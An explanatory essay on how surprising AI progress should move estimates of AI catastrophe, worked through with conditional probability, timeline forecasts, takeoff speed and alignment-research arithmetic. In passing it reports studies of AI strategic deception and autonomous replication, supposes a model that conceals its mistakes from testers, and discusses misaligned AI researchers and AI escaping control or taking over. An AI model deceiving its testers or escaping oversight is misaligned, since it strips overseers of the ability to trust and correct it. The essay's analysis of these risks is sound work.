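# How faster-than-expected AI progress bears on the probability of catastrophe

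## What capability news can do to a risk estimate

Many people who work on artificial intelligence believe that it could end in disaster for humanity, and some of them put a probability on it, nicknamed p(doom). Their estimates tend to go up when AI improves faster than they expected, such as when a new system does things they had thought were years away. Sometimes the increase is justified. Whether a given piece of progress should raise or lower the estimate, and by how much, depends on what else the person believes, and a little probability theory helps a lot in working this out.

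Capability news here means any new information about what AI systems can do or how fast they are improving, such as a release, a test result or an outside assessment. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Published estimates often concern other outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is speaking. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% for extinction, with no date in Axios' report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Because these estimates differ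 in outcome or time frame, readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the three people agree about the future or sharply disagree.

Hinton has also told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). He may well be right, but the arithmetic below concerns whether a person's guesses are consistent with one another, and wild guesses can be inconsistent as easily as careful ones.

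Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A sensible forecast spreads probability over a range of dates. In *My AI Opinions*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander keeps some probability on dates past 2045, partly to allow for being fundamentally wrong about everything. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. It is separate from timelines, so a person can expect takeoff to start soon but happen slowly. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff at the fast end of the range, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve their successors.

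A paradigm is a broad way of building AI. In the present one, developers train language models on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Progress within a paradigm comes from more compute (the calculation used to train or run a system) or better algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute produces). An overhang is unused compute or unapplied known methods that somebody could suddenly put to use, causing a jump in capability.

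### Ability and danger

None of these terms refers to harm, and neither does most capability news. A test score measures what a system can do, but whether the system is dangerous also depends on what it tends to do and what people let it do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a scenario in which AI escapes human control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The report describes capability alone as "not sufficient".

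Researchers test separately for dangerous capabilities and for a model's inclination to use its capabilities for harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called the second kind of test "alignment evaluations". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. It overlaps with control but is not the same. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but good enough safeguards might also contain a misaligned one.

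That last distinction comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, who also assessed the direct evidence of danger. They graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. No study did well on external validity, so nobody could be confident that the findings would carry over from artificial tests to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade does not cover current ones. Uuk and colleagues also criticize many evaluations for reporting performance numbers without connecting them to loss of control.

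There is plenty of evidence about AI capability but much less about danger, so inferring danger from capability requires an argument. Some arguments are direct. Capability is one of the three conditions, and Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. Most arguments, though, depend on an intermediate factor, such as the time left for safety research or the behaviour of rival developers, and each argument has to be assessed separately.

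### Expected news and surprises

Suppose a person has an estimate of the risk today and knows that a major new model will come out next year. It will either impress or disappoint. Today's estimate must equal the average of the two estimates the person expects to hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | impressive) × P(impressive) + P(catastrophe | disappointing) × P(disappointing)

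The vertical bar means "given". A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given some further fact. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He observed that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) reaches the same equality from a different intuition, that merely thinking about what one might observe adds no information and so cannot shift one's probabilities.

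The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. In his example, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 42% overall. This person has an 80% chance of ending up more worried. That is consistent with the rule, because the likely rise is 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32. It would be inconsistent to say 10% now while expecting GPT-6 to be scary smart and expecting to say 50% once it is.

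Carlsmith had noticed something similar in his own estimates. He had earlier put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then at 65%. Together those numbers implied about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine even if such AI existed, which was much calmer than he expected to feel.

So only the unexpected part of the news should move the estimate. Progress on trend can still be informative. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treated a year of progress on or somewhat above trend as evidence that fast progress would last, since progress could have leveled off soon after GPT-4 and had not. Someone who had thought it would probably level off learned a lot from that year, while someone who had trusted the trend learned little and so has little reason to be more afraid.

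The rule can fail when people expect their judgment to be distorted. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take it is no reason to believe you can fly now. Briggs concludes that people should match their expected future opinion only if they are certain they will respond to true evidence in the right way, and should come close to matching it if they are nearly certain. Someone who expects a slick demonstration to frighten them out of proportion therefore need not be frightened in advance, and should discount the fear when it comes.

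### When only the arrival date changes

The most direct effect of capability news is on timelines. Let q be a person's credence (degree of belief) that advanced AI arrives early, say before 2030. Let a be the conditional risk if it arrives early and b the conditional risk if it arrives late. Then:

Risk = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Now some news raises the credence in early arrival from q to q′. If a and b stay as they were, subtracting the old risk from the new one leaves:

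Change in risk = (q′ − q) × (a − b)

In words, the change in risk is the change in credence times the gap between the two conditional risks.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI comes early, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 15% if it comes late. Their overall risk estimate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15%, or 19.5%. Then a model comes out that was four times as probable if AI comes early as if it comes late. Multiplying the odds of early arrival by this likelihood ratio of four changes them from 30 to 70 to 120 to 70, a probability of 63%. Their credence in early arrival has more than doubled, while their overall risk estimate has risen 5 points to 24.5%.

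The same numbers illustrate the previous rule. Suppose the chance of seeing such a model was 80% if AI is coming early and 20% if it is coming late. A year without one would then have lowered the credence in early arrival to about 10% and the estimated risk to 16.5%. Before the event, the model had a 38% chance of appearing, which would raise the estimate to 24.5%, and a 62% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 16.5%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is about 19.5%, the same as the original estimate.

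| | Before | Model appears | No such model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in early arrival | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| Risk if early arrival is more dangerous (30% against 15%) | 19.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Risk if late arrival is more dangerous (15% against 30%) | 25.5% | 20.5% | 28.5% |

The bottom row swaps the two conditional risks, and the same news now lowers the estimate by 5 points. Which of the two is larger is an empirical question, not a mathematical one, and there are considerations on each side. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses hardware overhang and how quickly alignment work would reduce the danger, which bears on the value of delay. It also considers other existential risks. Those matter when deciding whether delay is good overall, but a pandemic during the delay would not be a catastrophe caused by AI, so it doesn't count toward this estimate.

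There is also a limit to how far news about timing can raise the estimate. If the risk is 30% given early arrival and 15% given late arrival, even certainty of early arrival would raise the estimate only to 30%. Someone who held those beliefs and went from 19.5% to 40% after a product launch must have changed their mind about something besides the date.

They may have had good reason. The formula assumes that the news leaves the conditional risks unchanged, a condition that philosophers call rigidity. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) describes ordinary Bayesian updating as appropriate when a person becomes certain of something new and their conditional beliefs stay the same. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, proves that both conditions are necessary. Capability news can easily violate the second. If the impressive model also turns out to conceal its mistakes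 from the people testing it, the risk given early arrival may go up from 30% to 35%. With the probability of early arrival now at 63%, that adds about 3 more points to the overall risk. If the model turns out to be unusually easy to monitor, the adjustment goes the other way. The split into early and late arrival can also hide a change of this kind. News that moves probability from 2080 to 2045 leaves the probability of late arrival the same, but it may change the risk given late arrival.

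Some conditional risk estimates are less sensitive to capability news. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment. News that superintelligence is closer is not by itself a reason to revise that prediction, but it makes the question of whether people will build it without such alignment more urgent.

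A change in the expected date of advanced AI can have a modest effect on a risk estimate, as one published example shows. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) itemises how the estimate changed over a year. Robins's credence that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "isn't coming soon" fell from 15% to 5%. Robins multiplies the probabilities of a chain of claims, and doom requires every claim to be true, including that AGI is coming soon. The risk is therefore zero without AGI soon, and it was about 44% with it, so a ten-point shift in credence adds 4.4 points of risk. Robins's "inside view", the estimate before any allowance for what other people think, rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. Some other changes roughly cancelled out. Evidence that more intelligent systems still misbehave raised the estimate, and the attention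 that governments and developers paid to recent incidents lowered it.

The headline figure rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because Robins changed the method after deciding that last year's heavy discounts for outside opinion were a mistake. Applying the new method to the old inside view gives 15.5%, so the year's news added about 2 points. A reader who saw only the two headline figures would have concluded that a year of AI progress had made catastrophe five times as likely.

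### Eventual risk and risk by a date

Eventual risk is the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens. Risk by a date is the probability that one happens before a stated year. Capability news can greatly change risk by a date without changing eventual risk.

Suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive at some point, that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that any catastrophe follows quickly. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 would then put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 6%. If that chance rises to 63%, the risk by 2030 more than doubles, to 12.6%, but the eventual risk stays at 20%. In the formula, a and b are equal and the gap is zero, so no amount of news about dates can change the eventual risk.

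The effect is smaller for estimates of risk by a later year. If the same person gave arrival by 2100 a 95% chance before the news and 98% after it, their estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 19% to 19.6%. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore truthfully report that the news had doubled their estimate or barely changed it, depending on the year each had chosen.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on the end date. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. In a survey from May and June 2026 that Robins cites, their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The survey counted any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is a lower bar than extinction but excludes a loss of control in which no one dies. The 2100 figure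 is 24 times the 2030 figure, so someone who heard the 2030 figure one year and the 2100 figure the next might wrongly conclude that forecasters had become much more worried.

People who doubt that advanced AI will ever arrive may also raise their estimate of eventual risk after good results, because those results are evidence that it will. If arrival carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, going from 90% to 95% confidence that AI will arrive raises the estimate of eventual risk from 18% to 19%. The effect shrinks as the doubt does, and it is zero for people who were already sure that AI was coming.

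### Why separate effects do not add up

A single release can shorten timelines, make a fast takeoff look more likely, strengthen the case for one paradigm over another and alarm the developer's rivals. Estimating how each of these affects the risk and adding the results will usually give the wrong total, because the estimates are correlated and all rely on the same piece of news.

A small example shows the error. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends only on takeoff speed, and is 30% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. Suppose also that the chance of a fast takeoff is 70% if AI comes early and 30% if it comes late, though whether early arrival really makes a fast takeoff more likely is disputed. The risk is then 24% if AI comes early and 16% if it comes late. As before, news raises the credence in early arrival from 30% to 63%.

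An analyst who studies timelines multiplies the rise in that credence by the 8-point gap and gets an increase in risk of about 2.7 points. A second analyst, who studies takeoff, finds that the news has raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 42% to 55%. Multiplying that rise by the 20-point gap in risk between fast and slow takeoff also gives about 2.7 points. Both analysts are correct, but they have measured the same effect at two places along one causal chain. The risk has risen from 18.4% to 21.1%, and adding their answers would give an increase of about 5.3 points, twice the true figure.

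In practice the overlap is usually partial, which makes it harder to spot. A person's conditional risk for early arrival probably already reflects hurried safety work, racing between developers and unprepared governments. If they raise their estimate for shorter timelines and then raise it again because the race has tightened, they count part of the race's effect twice. The same mistake can occur with reductions. Someone who believes that early arrival leaves less of an overhang, and has already included that in the conditional risk, should not lower their estimate again for the same reason.

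A similar mistake is to treat several test results for one model as independent evidence. If a developer publishes five results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 taken alone, multiplying all five would turn odds of 30 to 70 into near certainty. But the tests measure the strengths of the same system, so after the first good score the others are much less surprising.

The remedy is to divide the future into mutually exclusive scenarios, such as early arrival with a fast takeoff and early arrival with a slow one, multiply each scenario's probability by its conditional risk, and add the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does this for existential outcomes, splitting them into those that occur along with a specified AI catastrophe and those that occur without it, for instance through gradual and permanent disempowerment. The two probabilities sum to the total without any assumption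 of independence. The underlying causes may still interact, as when competitive pressure weakens safeguards, so a change in one can alter the estimates for several scenarios. Someone reading capability news therefore has to revise all the estimates together.

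## Shorter timelines and less time for alignment work

The most common reason for worrying more after a burst of progress is that it leaves less time to prepare. According to this argument, surprising progress makes advanced AI more likely to arrive early. If it does, researchers will have done less alignment work by then, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

The direction is plausible at each step, but the size of the effect is much harder to pin down.

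### How news becomes a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its timelines three times in 2026 and published its reasons each time. The first two revisions mainly concerned a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

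*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) relies mostly on time horizons, which are measured by the evaluation organization METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but new data moved their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady exponential with a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the arrival of an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

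By August the group preferred a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed in their simplest version that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives:

Months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The formula then gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would move the date to November 2027. Trusting employees' reports of their own productivity therefore brings the forecast forward by half a year.

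In a cruder check by the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

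| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The dates for the Automated Coder are medians, and all the forecasts from August onward assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The medians don't show that the forecasters nearly agreed on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive but disagreed widely on how late. In August, the three forecasters' 10th percentiles all fell in the first half of 2027, but Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070.

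The November change is also larger than it appears in the table, because the milestone is harder to reach. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The group changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which it inferred that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's model distribution, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November.

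When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, either the world is in the fast tail of the model's range or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both possibilities. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because it implied that the acceleration was growing more slowly. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and one based on self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from the model under which the observed result was so unlikely. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, the group also acknowledged that there was much less public evidence for the 1.7 figure than for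 the overall speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, drew a milder conclusion from the same news, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many of the updates were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded before the METR assessment, questions the coding measures. As AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of what AI researchers do, and automating their messier tasks could take many years longer.

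Fast progress can lengthen timelines if a forecaster had considered even faster progress plausible. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But he had taken seriously the possibility of much faster progress, with models reaching eight-hour tasks by then, and that hadn't happened. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. In the earlier example, where the risk is 30% if arrival is early and 15% if it is late, a ten-point fall in the probability of early arrival lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points.

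### How much preparation is lost

Suppose a research field does one unit of alignment work in its first year and its annual output grows by 30% a year. After n years it has done (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 units, or about 4 units in three years and 24 in eight. If dangerous AI arrives in three years instead of the expected eight, the field loses five-eighths of its time and about five-sixths of its work, because it would have been largest in the later years.

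This overstates the loss a little because it leaves out earlier work. A field that had been growing at 30% a year for a long time would already have done about 3.3 units of work, and would lose 73% of its eventual total. The field might also grow faster once people are alarmed, but even if it doubled in size every year, it would do only 7 units in three years.

Estimating how much this work reduces risk is harder. Suppose each unit of work removes one percentage point of risk. Then the risk is 20 points higher with arrival in three years than in eight. If instead each *doubling* of the total work removes four points, which is one way to represent diminishing returns, the gap is about 10 points. In the earlier example, news raised the credence in early arrival from 30% to 63%. That would add only 6.6 points to the overall risk estimate in the first case and 3.4 in the second, even though early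 arrival means losing five-sixths of the work.

### Risk as a function of the arrival date

A few people have tried to estimate directly how timelines affect the risk. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats superintelligence as a "step risk", with the danger concentrated at its arrival, unlike a "state risk" such as asteroid strikes, which accumulates over time. On this view, delay gives people time to reduce the danger before superintelligence arrives. The paper estimates that the risk would have been 50% if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022. McAleese reasoned that it should be above 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century given serious safety efforts, and below the 90% or more that might apply with no alignment work.

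McAleese estimates that each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. Diminishing returns would make the early years count most, while a growing field and more relevant experiments would make the later years more productive. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls at a fairly steady rate.

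At one point a year, Kokotajlo's April revision of about a year and a half would add 1.5 points of risk, if his whole distribution moved with the median. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei announcing a six-week delay in Anthropic's next training run, which would lower risk by about a tenth of a point at most. But the paper's estimate of one point a year is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. That is enough to compare AI with asteroids, but it means that a change of a year and a half could shift risk by anything from a fraction of a point to 15 points.

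Lifland, posting as elifland, started a forecasting thread on the forum LessWrong in 2022 because, as far as he knew, no survey had asked how AI risk varies with timelines. His own answers were:

| Arrival of AGI | Probability of arrival then | Risk of existential catastrophe if so |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
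| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Weighting the risks by the probabilities gives 50.45%, close to his direct guess of 50%. His risk estimate rises slowly as arrival gets earlier. It is 5 points higher for the middle of 2025–2030 than for the middle of the 2030s, seven and a half years later, or about two-thirds of a point per year. Even if he had been certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his overall estimate would have risen only to 60%.

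He reached this conclusion by dividing the futures in which things go well into three groups. In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so extra time hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve it mostly through hard technical work, and he thought extra time would matter most in this group. In the last 20%, governments and developers coordinate to slow down. He wasn't sure whether AI arriving later would help in that case, since the leading developers might by then care less about alignment.

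These are two people's intuitions from 2022, so their rough agreement on a point a year or less is weak evidence. Later views suggest a curve with a different shape. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, which would make the curve far steeper than one point a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that its proposal would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and judges that this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

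If Amodei is right, losing two years matters a great deal. But if success takes ten years of preparation, someone who expected to have four years and now expects two has little reason to raise their estimate of the risk, which should already have been high. So the people most pessimistic about alignment may have the least reason to raise their estimates when timelines shrink from short to very short. Mowshowitz's position is somewhat like this, since he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If news instead moves arrival from twenty years away to eight, someone who thinks ten years are necessary should be more alarmed than someone who shares Amodei's view.

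### Late arrivals are not all alike

The risks in Lifland's table are conditional on when AI arrives, so they reflect why it arrived late as well as the effect of the delay itself. Kokotajlo made this point in the 2022 thread. He thought humanity would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers with longer timelines than his, were right about the technology. Yet his estimate of the risk if AI arrived in 2042 was higher than he had expected, because some futures with such late arrival are "weird". His example was a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a successful 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds the AI. By then AI would be cheaper to build, the overhang larger and takeoff faster. He added that he was very unsure of his estimates for late arrival.

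The weird futures matter more as evidence of fast progress comes in. Suppose someone considers three possibilities, then sees a result that is four times as likely if advanced AI is technically within reach as if it is hard to build.

| | Risk | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Late, because AI is hard to build | 15% | 60% | 27% |
| Late, because something stopped it | 40% | 10% | 18% |

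The result is evidence against futures in which AI is hard to build, but not against those in which a ban or a war delays it. The risk of catastrophe if AI arrives late therefore rises from about 19% to 25%, although the risk within each kind of future is unchanged. The overall estimate rises from 22% to 27.7%. It would have risen only to 24.8% if the risk given late arrival had been held fixed.

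Interrupted futures could also be safer. If the interruption is a deliberate pause that researchers use well, and the risk after it is only 5%, the same news lowers the risk given late arrival from about 14% to 11%, and the overall estimate rises only from 18.5% to 21.4%. Kokotajlo's observation makes the risk given late arrival harder to estimate, but doesn't by itself raise it.

### Whether the lost work can be replaced

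More researchers can make up for some of the lost years. As McAleese's paper points out, they can work on separate subproblems in parallel, although each person may be less productive in a bigger field. To do 24 units of work in three years, the field in the model would need about six times its workforce. That would be a steep increase, but more funding could pay for much of it.

Extra money can't make up for lost time when each step of alignment work depends on the result of the one before. If a method requires five year-long rounds of training a model, studying its behavior and correcting the method, hiring six times as many people won't finish it in three years. The harm from a short timeline depends heavily on the length of the longest such sequence of steps, which nobody knows.

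Early alignment research may be worth less than later research, because a researcher working long before advanced AI arrives may study the wrong kind of system. McAleese expects alignment work to become more relevant as arrival approaches, and those final years will happen whether dangerous AI is three years away or eight. If only the last two years of research count, a field of constant size would lose nothing from the shorter timeline. In the model, however, the field grows, so it does 3 units of work in those two years if AI arrives in three years and 11 if it arrives in eight. It still loses 73% of the useful work, entirely because it had less time to grow. In a 2022 answer, Lifland allowed that, on some assumptions, longer timelines could even mean *less* time with strong systems to study.

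The most serious challenge to the argument is that AI may do most of the alignment research itself. The amount of work would then depend mainly on how capable the systems are and how much compute developers give them, and much less on how many years are available. If AI systems do 100 units of alignment work in the final stage, whenever that stage comes, the totals are 104 units with a short timeline and 124 with a long one. Losing five years then reduces the total by 16%, compared with 83% without the AI systems' work.

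That calculation counts a unit of AI work as equal to a unit of human work, which is doubtful where the results are hard to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt, who has since moved back toward expecting faster progress, estimated that AI's time horizons on software tasks that are easy to verify were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback available in a field seems to be the best single predictor of how quickly AI improves at it. Some alignment work gives quick feedback, such as building a better test for a known fault. AI may be much slower to master work that doesn't, such as establishing that a system smarter than its examiners has no hidden aims.

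If people must check the AI researchers' work before relying on it, human preparation matters again. Suppose three years of preparation lets people verify a fifth of that work, and eight years lets them verify four-fifths. The usable totals are then 24 and 104 units, so the short timeline yields 77% less usable work, nearly as large a reduction as when humans did everything.

The AI systems doing this research may also be misaligned. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Lifland's December estimate of many years already took into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he called "nebulous". AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more powerful.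 The 100 units are available only if enough time passes between the first systems that can do the work and the first that can escape control, and that interval depends much more on takeoff speed than on the year it begins.

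## Why earlier arrival could mean a slower takeoff

Early arrival may have an advantage if the time between the first very capable systems and the first that can escape control matters most. An advanced system trained soon would use a large share of the compute anyone can buy. Each stronger successor would need more, so developers would have to raise money, order chips and build data centers along the way. Takeoff would then be gradual, with a series of warnings. But if the right algorithms arrive only after chips have become cheap and plentiful, a developer could jump suddenly from a modest system to a far stronger one on existing hardware.

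In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the link between earlier arrival and a slower takeoff as a reason for the company's strategy. According to the passage reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, and a slower takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment. OpenAI still expected the final stages to go quickly.

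### The four claims

The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the strongest form of the argument. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. The argument depends on four claims.

One claim is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. "Continuous" means without sudden jumps. This matters separately from speed because, if researchers use each generation of AI to help align the next, they need the gap between generations to be small. A slow takeoff also has a drawback, since it gives more developers time to catch up with the leader.

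The argument depends most on the claim that early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, because the post concedes that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be even safer. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the risk. Later there might be more developers, and they might be less cautious and harder to coordinate. Compute could also jump later, through a hardware breakthrough, a surge of investment or the end of a ban on large training runs.

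The post's argument also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it. This is plausible, because during takeoff researchers can experiment on powerful systems and regulators can respond to something that exists. How much more it must be worth depends on how much a pause would shorten takeoff for each month it adds beforehand. One commenter on the post guessed that a pause would add six months before takeoff and shorten takeoff by three months. The pause would then be a mistake only if the months during takeoff were more than twice as valuable. Another commenter thought they were ten times as valuable for alignment research.

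Finally, the argument assumes that people can get through a slow takeoff safely. If alignment is so hard that they would fail anyway, a slower takeoff doesn't help much. The writers said they understood this assumption least well.

One commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. This objection is a serious problem for a company's strategy, but it matters less to someone reading capability news, who only wants to know whether early arrival and slow takeoff tend to go together.

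### Early arrival leaves room to spend

A reader in the LessWrong thread pointed out that if AI arrives very soon, developers will not yet have pushed compute to its limits, so they could respond to a breakthrough by multiplying their spending. In that sense, early arrival makes the overhang larger. OpenAI's claim makes more sense if "overhang" means the chips that accumulate while people wait for better algorithms. Both effects are real, and they push takeoff speed in opposite directions.

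Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, modeled the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He gave his probabilities for two assumptions about how much calculation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms:

| Length of takeoff | 10³⁶ operations needed | 10³¹ operations needed |
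|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The easier AGI is to build, the faster the takeoff. If full automation isn't very hard, it can't be much harder than partial automation, so it follows soon after partial automation. In the takeoffs that last less than a year, developers also scale up training quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips, which they can do only if they aren't already using that share.

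This is a problem for the overhang argument, because impressive results are usually evidence that AGI is easier to build than people thought. For example, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cut the estimated training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² operations after allowing for the AI research tasks that existing systems could already do. That is most of the way to the figure in the right-hand column.

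The relationship reverses if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. A slow takeoff then means that AI becomes useful for research long before it can do everything, and its help makes full automation arrive sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. The slower takeoff therefore gives two more years with strong systems but five fewer years before them. That is a good trade only if a year during takeoff is worth at least two and a half years beforehand.

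### Copies of the finished model

Training a model takes much more hardware than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. A developer that trains the first AI able to do research can therefore put many copies to work on research right away, even if no other chips are available.

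That weakens the idea that scarce compute forces takeoff to happen in steps, though compute could be even less scarce if AGI arrives late. Davidson estimated that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would by then be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models.

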